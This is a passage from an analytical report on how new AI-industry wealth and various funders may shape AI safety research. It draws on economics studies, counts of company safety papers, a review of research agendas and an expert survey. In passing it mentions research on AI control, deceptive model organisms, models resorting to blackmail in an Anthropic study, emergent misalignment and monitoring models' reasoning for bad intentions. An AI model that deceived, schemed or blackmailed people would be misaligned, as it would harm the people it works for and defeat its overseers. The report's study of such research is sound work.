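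Anthropic will own the fund outright as a limited liability company, so the fund can give to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The plan needed stockholders' approval. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that Anthropic had not said who would govern the fund, who could apply or when it would pay. The board can choose to add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline.

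This fund may not provide much money for safety researchers. Anthropic says it will continue its own safety and interpretability research inside the company, and that the fund is meant for other kinds of giving. Its main example is helping people whose jobs are affected by AI. Anthropic has also recently committed $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, but neither commitment is mainly for safety research.

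Employees are another large source. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, and early employees could get a three-to-one match. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports the company's estimate that a total of roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The new fund accounts for 5% and the founders' pledge for about 7.5%. If the estimate covers only these two and the employee scheme, employees' gifts and the matching shares make up the remaining 7.5%, or around $110 billion.

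Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic did let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, but most of the new wealth will become available too late to affect which PhD students American universities admit for autumn 2027.

A gift of shares may also take years to reach a researcher. Some employees will use donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor gives up ownership of the money and gets the tax deduction immediately but recommends grants later. A donor could therefore truthfully report giving away millions before any laboratory had received money.

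| Source | Wealth or pledge | Money committed or paid by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Assets of $167 billion at the end of 2025; $25 billion pledged | $1 billion approved and several hundred million paid, across all causes |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their equity, about $112 billion | No total published |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75 billion | No grants announced |
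| Anthropic's employees | Perhaps $110 billion with matching shares | No total published; most shares locked until spring |

### From billions in shares to millions for safety

The most widely quoted forecast of the new giving is $37 billion a year. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated it in May 2026, assuming that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would give away 10% a year of their philanthropic wealth of about $370 billion. Berger's figure of about $40 billion is essentially the same estimate, and he points out that it is less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

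The result of Ransohoff's calculation depends heavily on the rate of giving. The OpenAI Foundation planned to give 0.6% of its assets in its first year. If everyone in the calculation gave at that rate, the total would be $2.2 billion a year.

Only a fraction of either amount would go to safety research. If the fraction were 5%, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year under the 10% assumption, about as much as Manifund expected from all AI safety funders in 2026. At the OpenAI Foundation's planned rate, it would receive about $110 million. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows what share will go to safety, but the gap between the two results shows why future research budgets are hard to predict from the pledges alone.

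Giving the money away well may also be slow. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, says that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", and AI safety is already short of grantmakers.

Existing funders can respond to the new money before it arrives. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reasoned in December 2025 that if charities will have much more money next year, a donation is worth more to them now than it will be then. Berger has said that Coefficient Giving wants to spend faster in response to the expected growth in philanthropy. Some of the increase in AI safety funding in 2026 may therefore be an early effect of Anthropic's wealth, even though the money came from another donor.

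### New donors, but perhaps the same advisers

Whether this wealth broadens the funding base depends on who helps the new donors decide where to give. One reason to think it will mostly extend the existing base is Anthropic's connections to effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in 2019 about why he identified as an effective altruist. Dario Amodei and at least two colleagues have publicly pledged to give a tenth of their income to effective charities.

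New donors with little time are also likely to turn to advisers who already know the field. Coefficient Giving seeks donors giving more than $250,000 a year and lets them pay into funds that its staff run. Longview, Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar help with AI safety. Coefficient Giving's main donors were early investors in Anthropic, so people at the two organizations already have friends and interests in common.

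Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, also describes a worry that donors who got rich from AI will prefer organisations that don't threaten the industry. It suggests that PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are unlikely to receive much of the money. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. A rejected applicant's account is weak evidence of a funder's motives, and a grantmaker could turn down the group because it thinks the campaign won't work. But donors with valuable Anthropic shares would have a financial reason to reach the same conclusion.

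The new donors are more numerous and more varied than the current ones. Nearly 30 of Anthropic's approximately 5,300 employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from four rival laboratories combined, but only about one Anthropic employee in 180. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement. The OpenAI Foundation has its own staff and board, and Anthropic can choose yet another group to run its Public Benefit Fund.

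Even people inside effective altruism expect a wider range of funders. Berger said of Coefficient Giving, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role", and told Semafor that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Cameron Meyer Shorb, who leads the Wild Animal Initiative, says effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder, and expects medium-sized donors to matter a great deal. Both would benefit from the new money, though Berger's prediction is credible partly because it plays down his own organisation's importance.

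The donors' decisions will probably be less varied than the number of employees suggests. The seven founders have pledged about as much as all the other staff's pledges and the company's matching shares combined, and early employees got the best matching terms. Much will depend on a few very rich people and whom they ask for advice.

Suppose new donors gave $1 billion a year to AI safety alongside $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. If they all let Coefficient Giving choose the grants, the effective number of choosers would be one, regardless of the number of donors. If four independent advisers each directed a quarter of the new money, the effective number would be about 3.2. That would require several organisations able to judge hundreds of proposals, and building them takes longer than selling a donor's shares.

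The new money will probably bring in new donors before it brings in new people to decide what gets funded. It may also make the field's income more dependent on a single industry. The Next Web points out that a fall in AI companies' share prices would shrink the budget for independent scrutiny of those companies, possibly just when that scrutiny was most needed. If the $370 billion halved in value, giving 10% a year would produce $18.5 billion instead of $37 billion, and every adviser's clients would be affected at the same time.

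## What studies of other sciences show about money and research direction

Whether it matters that a few donors pay for most AI safety research depends on how strongly money affects what researchers do. Economists have studied this mainly in medical research, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of that research, keeps detailed records of who applies for grants and who wins them. Funding can change research in four ways:

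- *Selection.* Money affects who can enter a field and who stays, even if nobody already in it changes topic.
- *Switching.* A funder pays researchers to take up a topic they would not otherwise have chosen.
- *Risk.* The length and conditions of a grant affect whether researchers try things that may fail.
- *Crowding out or in.* One funder's decision leads others to give less or more.

### The price of a new topic

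Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated what it takes to get established scientists to change research direction. He studied targeted calls, in which the NIH sets aside money, typically $2–3 million in total, for research on a narrow subject. Scientists can ignore these calls and submit their own ideas to the NIH's ordinary competitions.

Myers compared each call with each scientist's earlier publications, using a program that scores two texts as similar when they share rare terms. He then checked which scientists applied to which calls, across about 20 million pairs. A scientist who applies to a call far from their earlier work presumably thinks the money is worth the trouble, so Myers could use these decisions to estimate how much extra money makes up for a given amount of extra distance.

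A funder has to offer about four times as much money in expectation to get a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work. That is a fairly small change. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about average. The virologist would want four times the expected funding to choose the HIV-related project over the dengue one, although an outsider might struggle to tell the two apart.

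The abstract of an early version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the fourfold increase as an extra $1 million a year. Myers (2019) restates the result in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, writing that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change 30% of what they do, about twice the $1.9 million that an average award in his data pays over its lifetime.

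Some of the cost of getting scientists to change subject is for equipment, since a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also have years of specialised training, and many like the subject they already work on. Part of the cost may depend on the particular subjects being funded. NIH staff told Myers that they often write targeted calls to fill gaps that scientists have neglected. If scientists neglected those subjects because they found them dull, it would take less money to move them to a more attractive subject equally far from their current work.

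Few scientists apply to any given call for proposals, and those who do mostly already do similar work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% of scientists by similarity to the call affects applications roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer has a much smaller effect. A funder who receives many good applications on a new topic may therefore have reached scientists who were already working on something close to it.

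Winning a grant changes what scientists publish, at least for a while. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Targeted calls may still be worthwhile, since Myers also found that the scientists who pursue them may be productive enough to more than offset the extra cost.

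### A worked example for AI safety

Suppose a computer vision lab usually has a one-in-four chance of winning a grant worth $400,000 a year, about the average first-year award in Myers' data. Its expected funding from each application is $100,000 a year. A donor wants the lab to apply for a grant on a safety topic one standard deviation further from its past work than its usual next project. Myers' estimate implies that the donor would have to raise the expected funding from that application to $400,000 a year.

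The donor can do this by offering larger grants or better odds.

| Chance of winning the safety grant | Grant needed per year | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5%, as in the Alignment Project | $5.3 million | $16 million |
| 25%, the same as for ordinary grants | $1.6 million | $4.8 million |
| 50% | $800,000 | $2.4 million |
| 100%, an offer to one chosen lab | $400,000 | $1.2 million |

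Real safety programmes offer much less. The larger Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards came to about $375,000 a year if they ran for the full four years. AI Forge pays up to $1.5 million for 12 months, which almost reaches the $1.6 million in the table, but only if the odds of winning are one in four. If the nearly 130 universities that answered DARPA's request for information all competed for ten awards, each would have an expected gain of about $115,000, hardly more than the lab expects from staying where it is.

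Yet researchers sent the Alignment Project more than 800 applications. Many of them probably already worked close to the subject, or were willing to spend a few days on a short form in addition to their usual applications. Myers' estimate is for the average scientist, while a fund with 60 grants needs only the 60 best of those who would change direction for little money. The large response is good evidence that a funding call can attract applicants without paying millions to each lab, but not that many of them changed direction.

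The example suggests that a donor's money goes further on doctoral students than on persuading an established lab to change direction. Getting this lab to move at its usual odds costs an extra $1.2 million a year. At the $80,000 a year used earlier for an American doctoral student, the same money would pay for 15 students who have no established research programme to give up. Myers didn't study students, and they would still need supervisors, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

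A funder can also pose questions closer to researchers' current work instead of paying them more to move further from it, as the Alignment Project did with separate questions for each discipline. This works only for parts of the problem that a discipline's existing methods can reach. Myers measured small changes in direction, and his data don't show that the price keeps quadrupling with each further standard deviation. His estimate therefore shouldn't be extended at that rate to a much bigger move, such as from vision research to the theory of deceptive AI.

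### Who stays in the field

A funder can change a field without persuading any researchers to change what they study, if the ones it stops paying leave. The American military did this on a large scale in the 1970s. The Department of Defense had been the most important funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering. By the middle of the decade, it had cut this funding by nearly two-thirds under political pressure, and the funding never fully recovered.

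*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that after the cuts, universities had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Early-career scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. In the areas most exposed to the cuts, the number of defence patents that drew on science rose at first, so someone evaluating the cuts after a few years might have called them a success. The number then went into a long decline.

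People can lose their jobs after even a short gap in funding. Tham (2020) studied NIH grants whose renewal was delayed. In the two years around the delay, the affected labs cut their spending by over 20% in an average month and by over 90% in the worst one. Most of the cuts were to payments to employees. Labs with other grants cut less.

The source of the money may matter as well as the amount. *The Color of Money* (Babina, He and colleagues), an early version of a study discussed below, found that researchers with a higher share of federal funding were more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company. A higher share of private funding had the opposite effects.

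People already in a field can also keep others out. Graff Zivin and his co-authors (2015) studied the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After the deaths, papers by the scientists' collaborators dropped sharply, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many came from people who had not worked in the area before. The barriers that had kept these people out were intellectual and social as well as financial, so a new donor who relies on a field's leading figures for advice may leave most of them in place.

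### Room to fail

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He got the grant, spent most of his effort on the third project anyway, and later shared a Nobel Prize for that work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a comparison between two kinds of funding. The story also shows that grant holders don't always do what their funders recommend.

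The NIH's standard grant typically ran for three to five years and paid for a project with defined results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, instead appointed individual researchers, usually for five years. Its first review was lenient, and it renewed most researchers at least once. Those who lost their appointment still got two more years of money while they looked for other support. In theory, these terms should encourage exploration, since a scientist can survive an early failure and still gains from a later success.

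Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who depended mainly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes scientists before the appointments. The appointments raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

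Azoulay and colleagues see the failures as a sign of riskier research, but total output rose by about as much, so failures made up roughly the same share of the papers. The scientists' choice of topics is better evidence. After their appointments, their papers' subject terms were newer and overlapped less with those of their earlier work.

The main doubt about this study is that the institute picked its scientists for their promise. Weighting the comparison group corrects for differences between the two groups' records, but the judges may have seen something that the records don't show. Hughes scientists also received generous budgets together with long appointments, freedom and detailed feedback, so the results can't show which part produced the effect. A donor who copied only the five-year term might see a much smaller effect.

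Still, a doubling of the most-cited papers is a large effect, and several AI safety funders do the opposite of what the institute did. AI Forge allows 12 months, the Alignment Project ties payments to milestones, and Schmidt Sciences usually funds long projects one year at a time. These rules are probably a poor fit for alignment theory.

### When one funder replaces another

A cut by one funder does less damage if another replaces the money, but the new funder may want something different. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues studied this at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They linked records of every research grant, and everyone paid from it, to tax records, patents and medical publications. Their main analysis covers about 18,000 people.

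Babina and her co-authors looked for narrow fields in which total federal funding suddenly and temporarily fell by at least 40%. They compared researchers already in those fields with researchers in fields without such cuts. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so the cuts probably caused the differences that appeared afterwards.

| Outcome for an affected researcher | Change after the federal cut |
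|---|---|
| Total research funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down by about 80% of the average |

Private money replaced only part of what researchers had lost. The missing publications were mostly the more basic and more highly cited ones, and the extra patents were cited less than usual. Researchers who had recently won a grant were unaffected, presumably because they didn't need new money yet.

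Babina and colleagues think patenting rose mainly because companies attach conditions to their support; a shortage of money alone can't explain the increase. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or build a business on them, whereas industry contracts give the sponsor broad rights. When a company owned one of the patents, that company had funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

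For AI safety, this result applies most directly to company funding that comes with conditions, such as Thinking Machines Lab's credits. It is a poor guide to what happens when philanthropists replace a government as funder, because the private funders in the study were companies, and charitable donors have no comparable reason to want patents.

Private money can also push out public money. In 2004, the American government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, and gave the growth of corporate funding as one of its reasons. This is a single case, and the stated reason may not have been the real one. But computer science is the discipline closest to AI safety, and officials who see billions of dollars coming from Anthropic's shareholders could reason the same way.

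### Many funders can make the same choice

Research on concentrated funding is mostly about the people who receive grants, and its central question is whether a funder gets more from a few elite scientists with large budgets or from many teams with small ones. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) screened 3,567 articles on the subject for *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* and examined 92 closely. The worry in AI safety is about concentration among donors, because one donor could fund a thousand small teams and still decide what counts as a good idea.

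Evidence on that second kind of concentration is scarce. Several studies have measured how unequally a single organisation distributes its money, but Madsen and Aagaard write in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* that few have measured inequality across a whole funding system.

Research on CRISPR, a gene-editing technology developed from a bacterial immune system, gives a partial view of how funding relates to research direction. *Funding CRISPR* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Hornbostel and colleagues, 2022) used the acknowledgements in published papers to compare four large American government agencies with four large foundations. Together, the agencies supported everything from the biology of bacterial immunity to new editing tools and their use in medical research. Three of the foundations concentrated on the editing technology, while the fourth,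 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, supported a mix of research closer to that of the National Institutes of Health.

Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues also mapped who had funded the most-cited CRISPR papers from two groups of universities. Funders of the Harvard, MIT and Broad Institute group included 16 foundations and charities and 12 government bodies. Many of the foundations had backed the same work, Feng Zhang's search for new cutting enzymes. Smaller foundations were especially likely to fund the same work as others, while larger ones more often supported projects on their own.

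Sixteen charities with similar tastes may therefore add less variety than sixteen with different tastes. An effective number of funders calculated from budgets alone would not account for this similarity.

The study can't show that the foundations steered the research. They may have funded a scientist who was already succeeding, and acknowledgements don't include how much each funder paid. Some of the pattern also has an ordinary explanation. For example, one of the foundations exists to support chemistry in Texas and never set out to cover a whole field.

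### How well the results apply to AI safety

Switching into AI safety is probably easier than switching topics in medical research. A machine learning researcher who takes up interpretability can keep the same programming tools and often the same models, while a biologist who changes topics may need new instruments and animals. AI safety is also a young field, so there is less specialised literature to learn. The fourfold estimate is therefore more likely to be too high for AI safety than too low, at least for people who already work on machine learning. A philosopher or an economist could have to move as far from their previous work as any scientist in Myers' data.

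A lab loses less by switching topics when its main expense is computing rather than laboratory equipment, because it can use the same chips for the new topic. But some topics require many chips. Five researchers with the computing budget of Anthropic's fellows would spend $900,000 a year on computing, more than twice the average first-year NIH award. Because only people with access to that much computing can study these topics, a funder can decide which research happens without changing anyone's preferences.

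High industry salaries probably make selection more important than it was in most of these studies. Anthropic's fellows earn the equivalent of about $200,000 a year, over five times the NSF's doctoral stipend. No ordinary research grant can match that, because most of the money goes to running a lab. The cuts to military research in the 1970s may be the closest parallel, because they also affected technical people whom industry wanted to hire.

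One large difference is that safety researchers who leave a university for an AI company may continue safety research there, with better models and more computing power. They then lose the freedom to choose topics without an employer's approval and to train students, but a count of people working on safety would not show this.

Publications are also harder to use as a measure in AI safety. Babina's team counted papers in PubMed, a medical database that covers little computer science, and Myers' distances depend on the standard vocabulary of medical research. Much AI safety work first appears on forums and company websites, so anyone repeating these studies for the field would first have to decide what to count.

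## What publications and surveys show about which topics get done

AI companies employ many safety researchers, and Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that these companies would do anyway. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, they collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

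### What the companies published

Delaney and his co-authors looked through the companies' websites and searched a large preprint server for papers that had safety terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the companies. They kept papers that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to one category.

| Topic | What the researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
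|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even when the answers are hard to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a system's tendency to acquire power | 3 | 4% |
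| Honesty | Make models report what they actually believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find alternatives to current methods that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Build models with a known fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
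| Control | Keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The first two topics account for 50 of the 80 papers. The concentration index used earlier for funders is 0.24 for topics, about what it would be if the companies had divided their published research equally among four topics.

Some of the low numbers result from the method. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, but it didn't meet the search criteria. The company also had a team for game theory and multi-agent systems, so the zero for multi-agent safety doesn't mean nobody was working on it. Companies may also keep some robustness research secret, because describing a defence can help an attacker get around it.

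### Three incentives and their predictions

Delaney and colleagues explain the pattern by asking whether each topic improves a company's reputation, helps it comply with regulation or makes its products more useful. Human feedback does all three, because training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes it more helpful, less likely to offend users and less likely to produce illegal content such as hate speech.

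Research on model organisms benefits a company much less. A developer that builds a deceptive model to study deception risks alarming headlines and gives regulators evidence for new rules. The developer may also be easier to sue after an accident, since the research shows it knew about the danger. No single company gains much from work on multi-agent safety, because nobody knows whom to blame when systems from several companies interact and something fails. Safety by design could mean abandoning deep learning, the method behind all of these companies' main products.

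Interpretability fits this explanation poorly. Customers rarely notice it and its commercial benefits are indirect, yet it is the second-largest topic, with almost a quarter of the papers. Delaney and his co-authors suggest that it helps companies recruit technical staff, but also that it may reflect the values and history of Anthropic, which produced 12 of the interpretability papers. They count 17 such papers in one passage and 19 elsewhere, so Anthropic's share was between 63% and 71%, and its preferences may explain most of the work on this topic.

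These incentives can be used to explain almost any result after the fact, so predictions are a better test of the explanation. Delaney and his co-authors expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* allows a rough check. Arb spent about two hours on each of several dozen research agendas, using papers, a year of Twitter posts, and posts on the Alignment Forum (a site for technical discussion). The review covers all kinds of organisations and includes blog posts, so its numbers aren't comparable with those from the 80 papers.

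Delaney and his co-authors expected companies to take up control if outsiders showed that it was promising, and that prediction has held up well. Researchers at Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, developed the approach. By late 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both had staff assigned to it, and Arb lists 22 papers and posts on the topic. Philanthropic money plausibly started work on a topic that companies then adopted, although companies also had more reason to care about control as their models became more capable.

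The prediction about model organisms seems to have held up less well. Anthropic published the study in which models resorted to blackmail, and OpenAI published work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Both companies publicised faults that they supposedly had good reasons to keep quiet about. Delaney and his co-authors had allowed for an exception at Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered model organisms, but not at OpenAI.

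New topics can also appear quickly. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. In the 2024 count, this monitoring was one technique within the small honesty category. By the end of 2025 it was a separate research agenda, with 17 listed papers and posts and funding from all three companies. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to what companies neglect now.

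### Agendas with one funder and with several

Arb Research also names funders for most of the agendas it covers, along with estimates of how many people work on each. It lists a single funder for some agendas and several for others.

| Agenda | Aim | Listed funders | Estimated staff | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Explain how narrow bad training spreads | Coefficient Giving | 10–50 | 17 |
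| Mild optimisation | Make AI systems settle for "good enough" instead of maximising a goal | Google DeepMind | 10–50 | 4 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method would work with enough resources | UK AI Security Institute | 5–10 | 4 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Adapt the brain's social instincts for AI | Astera Institute | 1–5 | 6 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into understandable features | AI companies, Long-Term Future Fund, Coefficient Giving and others | 50–100 | 44 |
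| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | Coefficient Giving, MacArthur Foundation, British and Canadian institutes, AI companies | 10–50 | 18 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Prove that an AI system's outputs meet a safety specification | ARIA, Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifund, Mila/CIFAR | 10–100 | 5 |
| Scientist AI | Build AI that explains the world without acting in it | ARIA, Gates Foundation, Future of Life Institute, Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences | 1–10 | 2 |
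| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers people and AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving | 3 | 6 |

An agenda with more funders doesn't necessarily have more researchers. The learning-theoretic agenda has four funders and three people working on it, while emergent misalignment has one listed funder and at least ten people. Extra funders mainly protect an agenda if one of them leaves, so the learning-theoretic agenda looks less vulnerable to losing a funder than emergent misalignment does.

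Having many funders offers less protection if they think alike. Sparse coding is one of the most popular agendas in the review, and Arb describes its funders as "everyone, roughly". In 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from one of sparse coding's main techniques and made that research a lower priority. Many funders had backed the same idea, much as several foundations backed the same CRISPR research. Funders can also share a background. Arb lists three for research on how abilities develop during a model's training: Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, a group of funds that includes the Long-Term Future Fund.

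Other agendas have several funders and no listed support from Coefficient Giving. The 15 to 30 people building AI tools that explain other AI systems are funded by Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and two OpenAI co-founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Between 30 and 60 people work on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, and the only funders Arb names for them are "various academic groups". So general university funding may support more people on that subject than specialist donors support on some of the best-known alignment theories.

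Of the roughly 60 agendas outside evaluations, Arb lists AI companies as funders of more than 30 and Coefficient Giving as a funder of fewer than 20. Companies also fund about half of Coefficient Giving's agendas. Coefficient Giving is the dominant philanthropic funder, but companies support a wider range of topics. These counts give every agenda equal weight, whether three people work on it or hundreds. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on improving models' behaviour through repeated rounds of training, mostly in companies' product teams. The estimate of 600 technical safety staff in the whole field must leave out most of these people.

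### How far to trust the lists

Arb's lists of funders are too incomplete to support fine comparisons, and an agenda with no listed funder may still have funding. Arb lists no funder for control, although Redwood Research alone has a grant of more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving. It also lists none for reverse-engineering models' internal mechanisms, although it says 100 to 200 people work on this.

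The single-funder labels have similar problems. OpenAI staff wrote one of the papers on emergent misalignment, so Coefficient Giving can't have paid for all of that work. Only one of the four items listed under mild optimisation also appears among DeepMind's own outputs. Roland Pihlakas wrote or co-wrote the other three, and Arb doesn't include him among the DeepMind researchers it names.

Coefficient Giving paid for the review. That gives Arb little reason to exaggerate or hide the funder's role, but the review's view of the field is close to Coefficient Giving's. It excludes misuse and policy and relies partly on a forum where alignment researchers talk to each other. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the previous edition, was meant to help funders see what others had already funded and how much they had spent, but says this "proves to be hard".

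The staffing estimates are rough, but they show that theory is a small part of the field. The eight theoretical agendas with an estimate, including self-modifying agents and the learning-theoretic agenda, have between 14 and 73 people in total. Arb estimates that more than 100 people work on safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading centre for the theory of agents, said it moved away from the subject because it had become pessimistic that the work would produce significant results in time. If this explanation is right, at least part of the decline in theoretical work came from researchers changing their minds rather than from funders' impatience.

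### How a study of acknowledgements would work

Funding statements in papers would be better evidence than Arb's lists because they link each funder to specific research. Fajardo-Ortiz and his colleagues used such statements to compare funders of CRISPR research, and someone could do the same for AI safety.

To compare the mix of topics that each funder supports, researchers would first define AI safety and collect papers that meet the definition, including work published only on forums or company websites. They would then extract each funding statement and combine different names for the same funder, such as Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving. They would also have to trace regranted money, since part of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund may have come from Open Philanthropy. Other people would sort the papers by topic without seeing the funders' names.

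Shared funding would complicate the results. The 2020 paper on adaptive attacks lists seven funders. If each gets full credit, the paper is counted seven times. If they split the credit equally, Open Philanthropy gets 14%, regardless of how much it contributed. Forum posts often have no funding statement, and company employees usually list an employer instead of a grant. The study would therefore work best for university papers, where non-EA money is most common.

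The most useful publication study would follow the same authors over time. If their topics moved towards a funder's priorities only after the first grant, that would suggest the funding influenced their choice of topics. If they were already working on those topics, the funder probably chose them for that reason.

### What experts would do with $10 million

Paper counts can't show which research was never done because nobody would fund it. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers what additional funding would achieve. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written leading papers in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area, a response rate of about 10%.

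Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. *Importance* meant that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. *Tractability* meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a score out of 25.

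| Area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
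| Tests of cyber-attack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means very little because each area received fewer than three ratings on average, with respondents rating about five areas each. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, its score would have fallen to 18.4, the lowest in the table. Oversight of AI agents has the most reliable position of the five because nine people rated it.

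The broader pattern is more believable. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas concern better tests for dangerous abilities, and research on interactions between AI agents also scored well. Only 11% of the companies' papers in the 2024 count were about safety evaluations, and none were classified as multi-agent research. Outside money for evaluations is also useful even if companies spend a lot on them. As Delaney and colleagues point out, a company has a reason to design tests that its own models will pass, and a contractor who depends on the company's business has a similar reason to be lenient.

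Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Some involve security engineering, such as controlling access to models, protecting the supply chain, and securing data during processing. Others involve understanding models more deeply, including how they reason internally and how to extract knowledge that doesn't appear in their outputs. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need larger programmes lasting more than two years.

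$10 million is a typical size for programmes run by funders outside effective altruism, such as Schmidt Sciences' first safety programme and OpenAI's Fast Grants. If the respondents are right, a programme of this size can do a lot for evaluations and monitoring, but secure infrastructure and deep interpretability would depend more on companies, Coefficient Giving, or governments willing to spend as much as ARIA does.

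The $10 million question also puts slow research at a disadvantage. A theory that needs eight years to develop can't make measurable progress in two, however important it is, and O'Brien and his co-authors acknowledge that their definition counts against such work. They also left out areas that got two or fewer ratings on either question. That is statistically sensible, but it makes topics with fewer experts less likely to appear in a ranking meant to help funders find neglected work.

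O'Brien and his co-authors report that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions, and call this a strong signal for funders. The signal is weaker than they suggest, because most respondents were invited for having written about one of these areas, and they rated only subjects they knew. Most people would expect $10 million for their own subject to achieve something.

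### Why so few studies involve people

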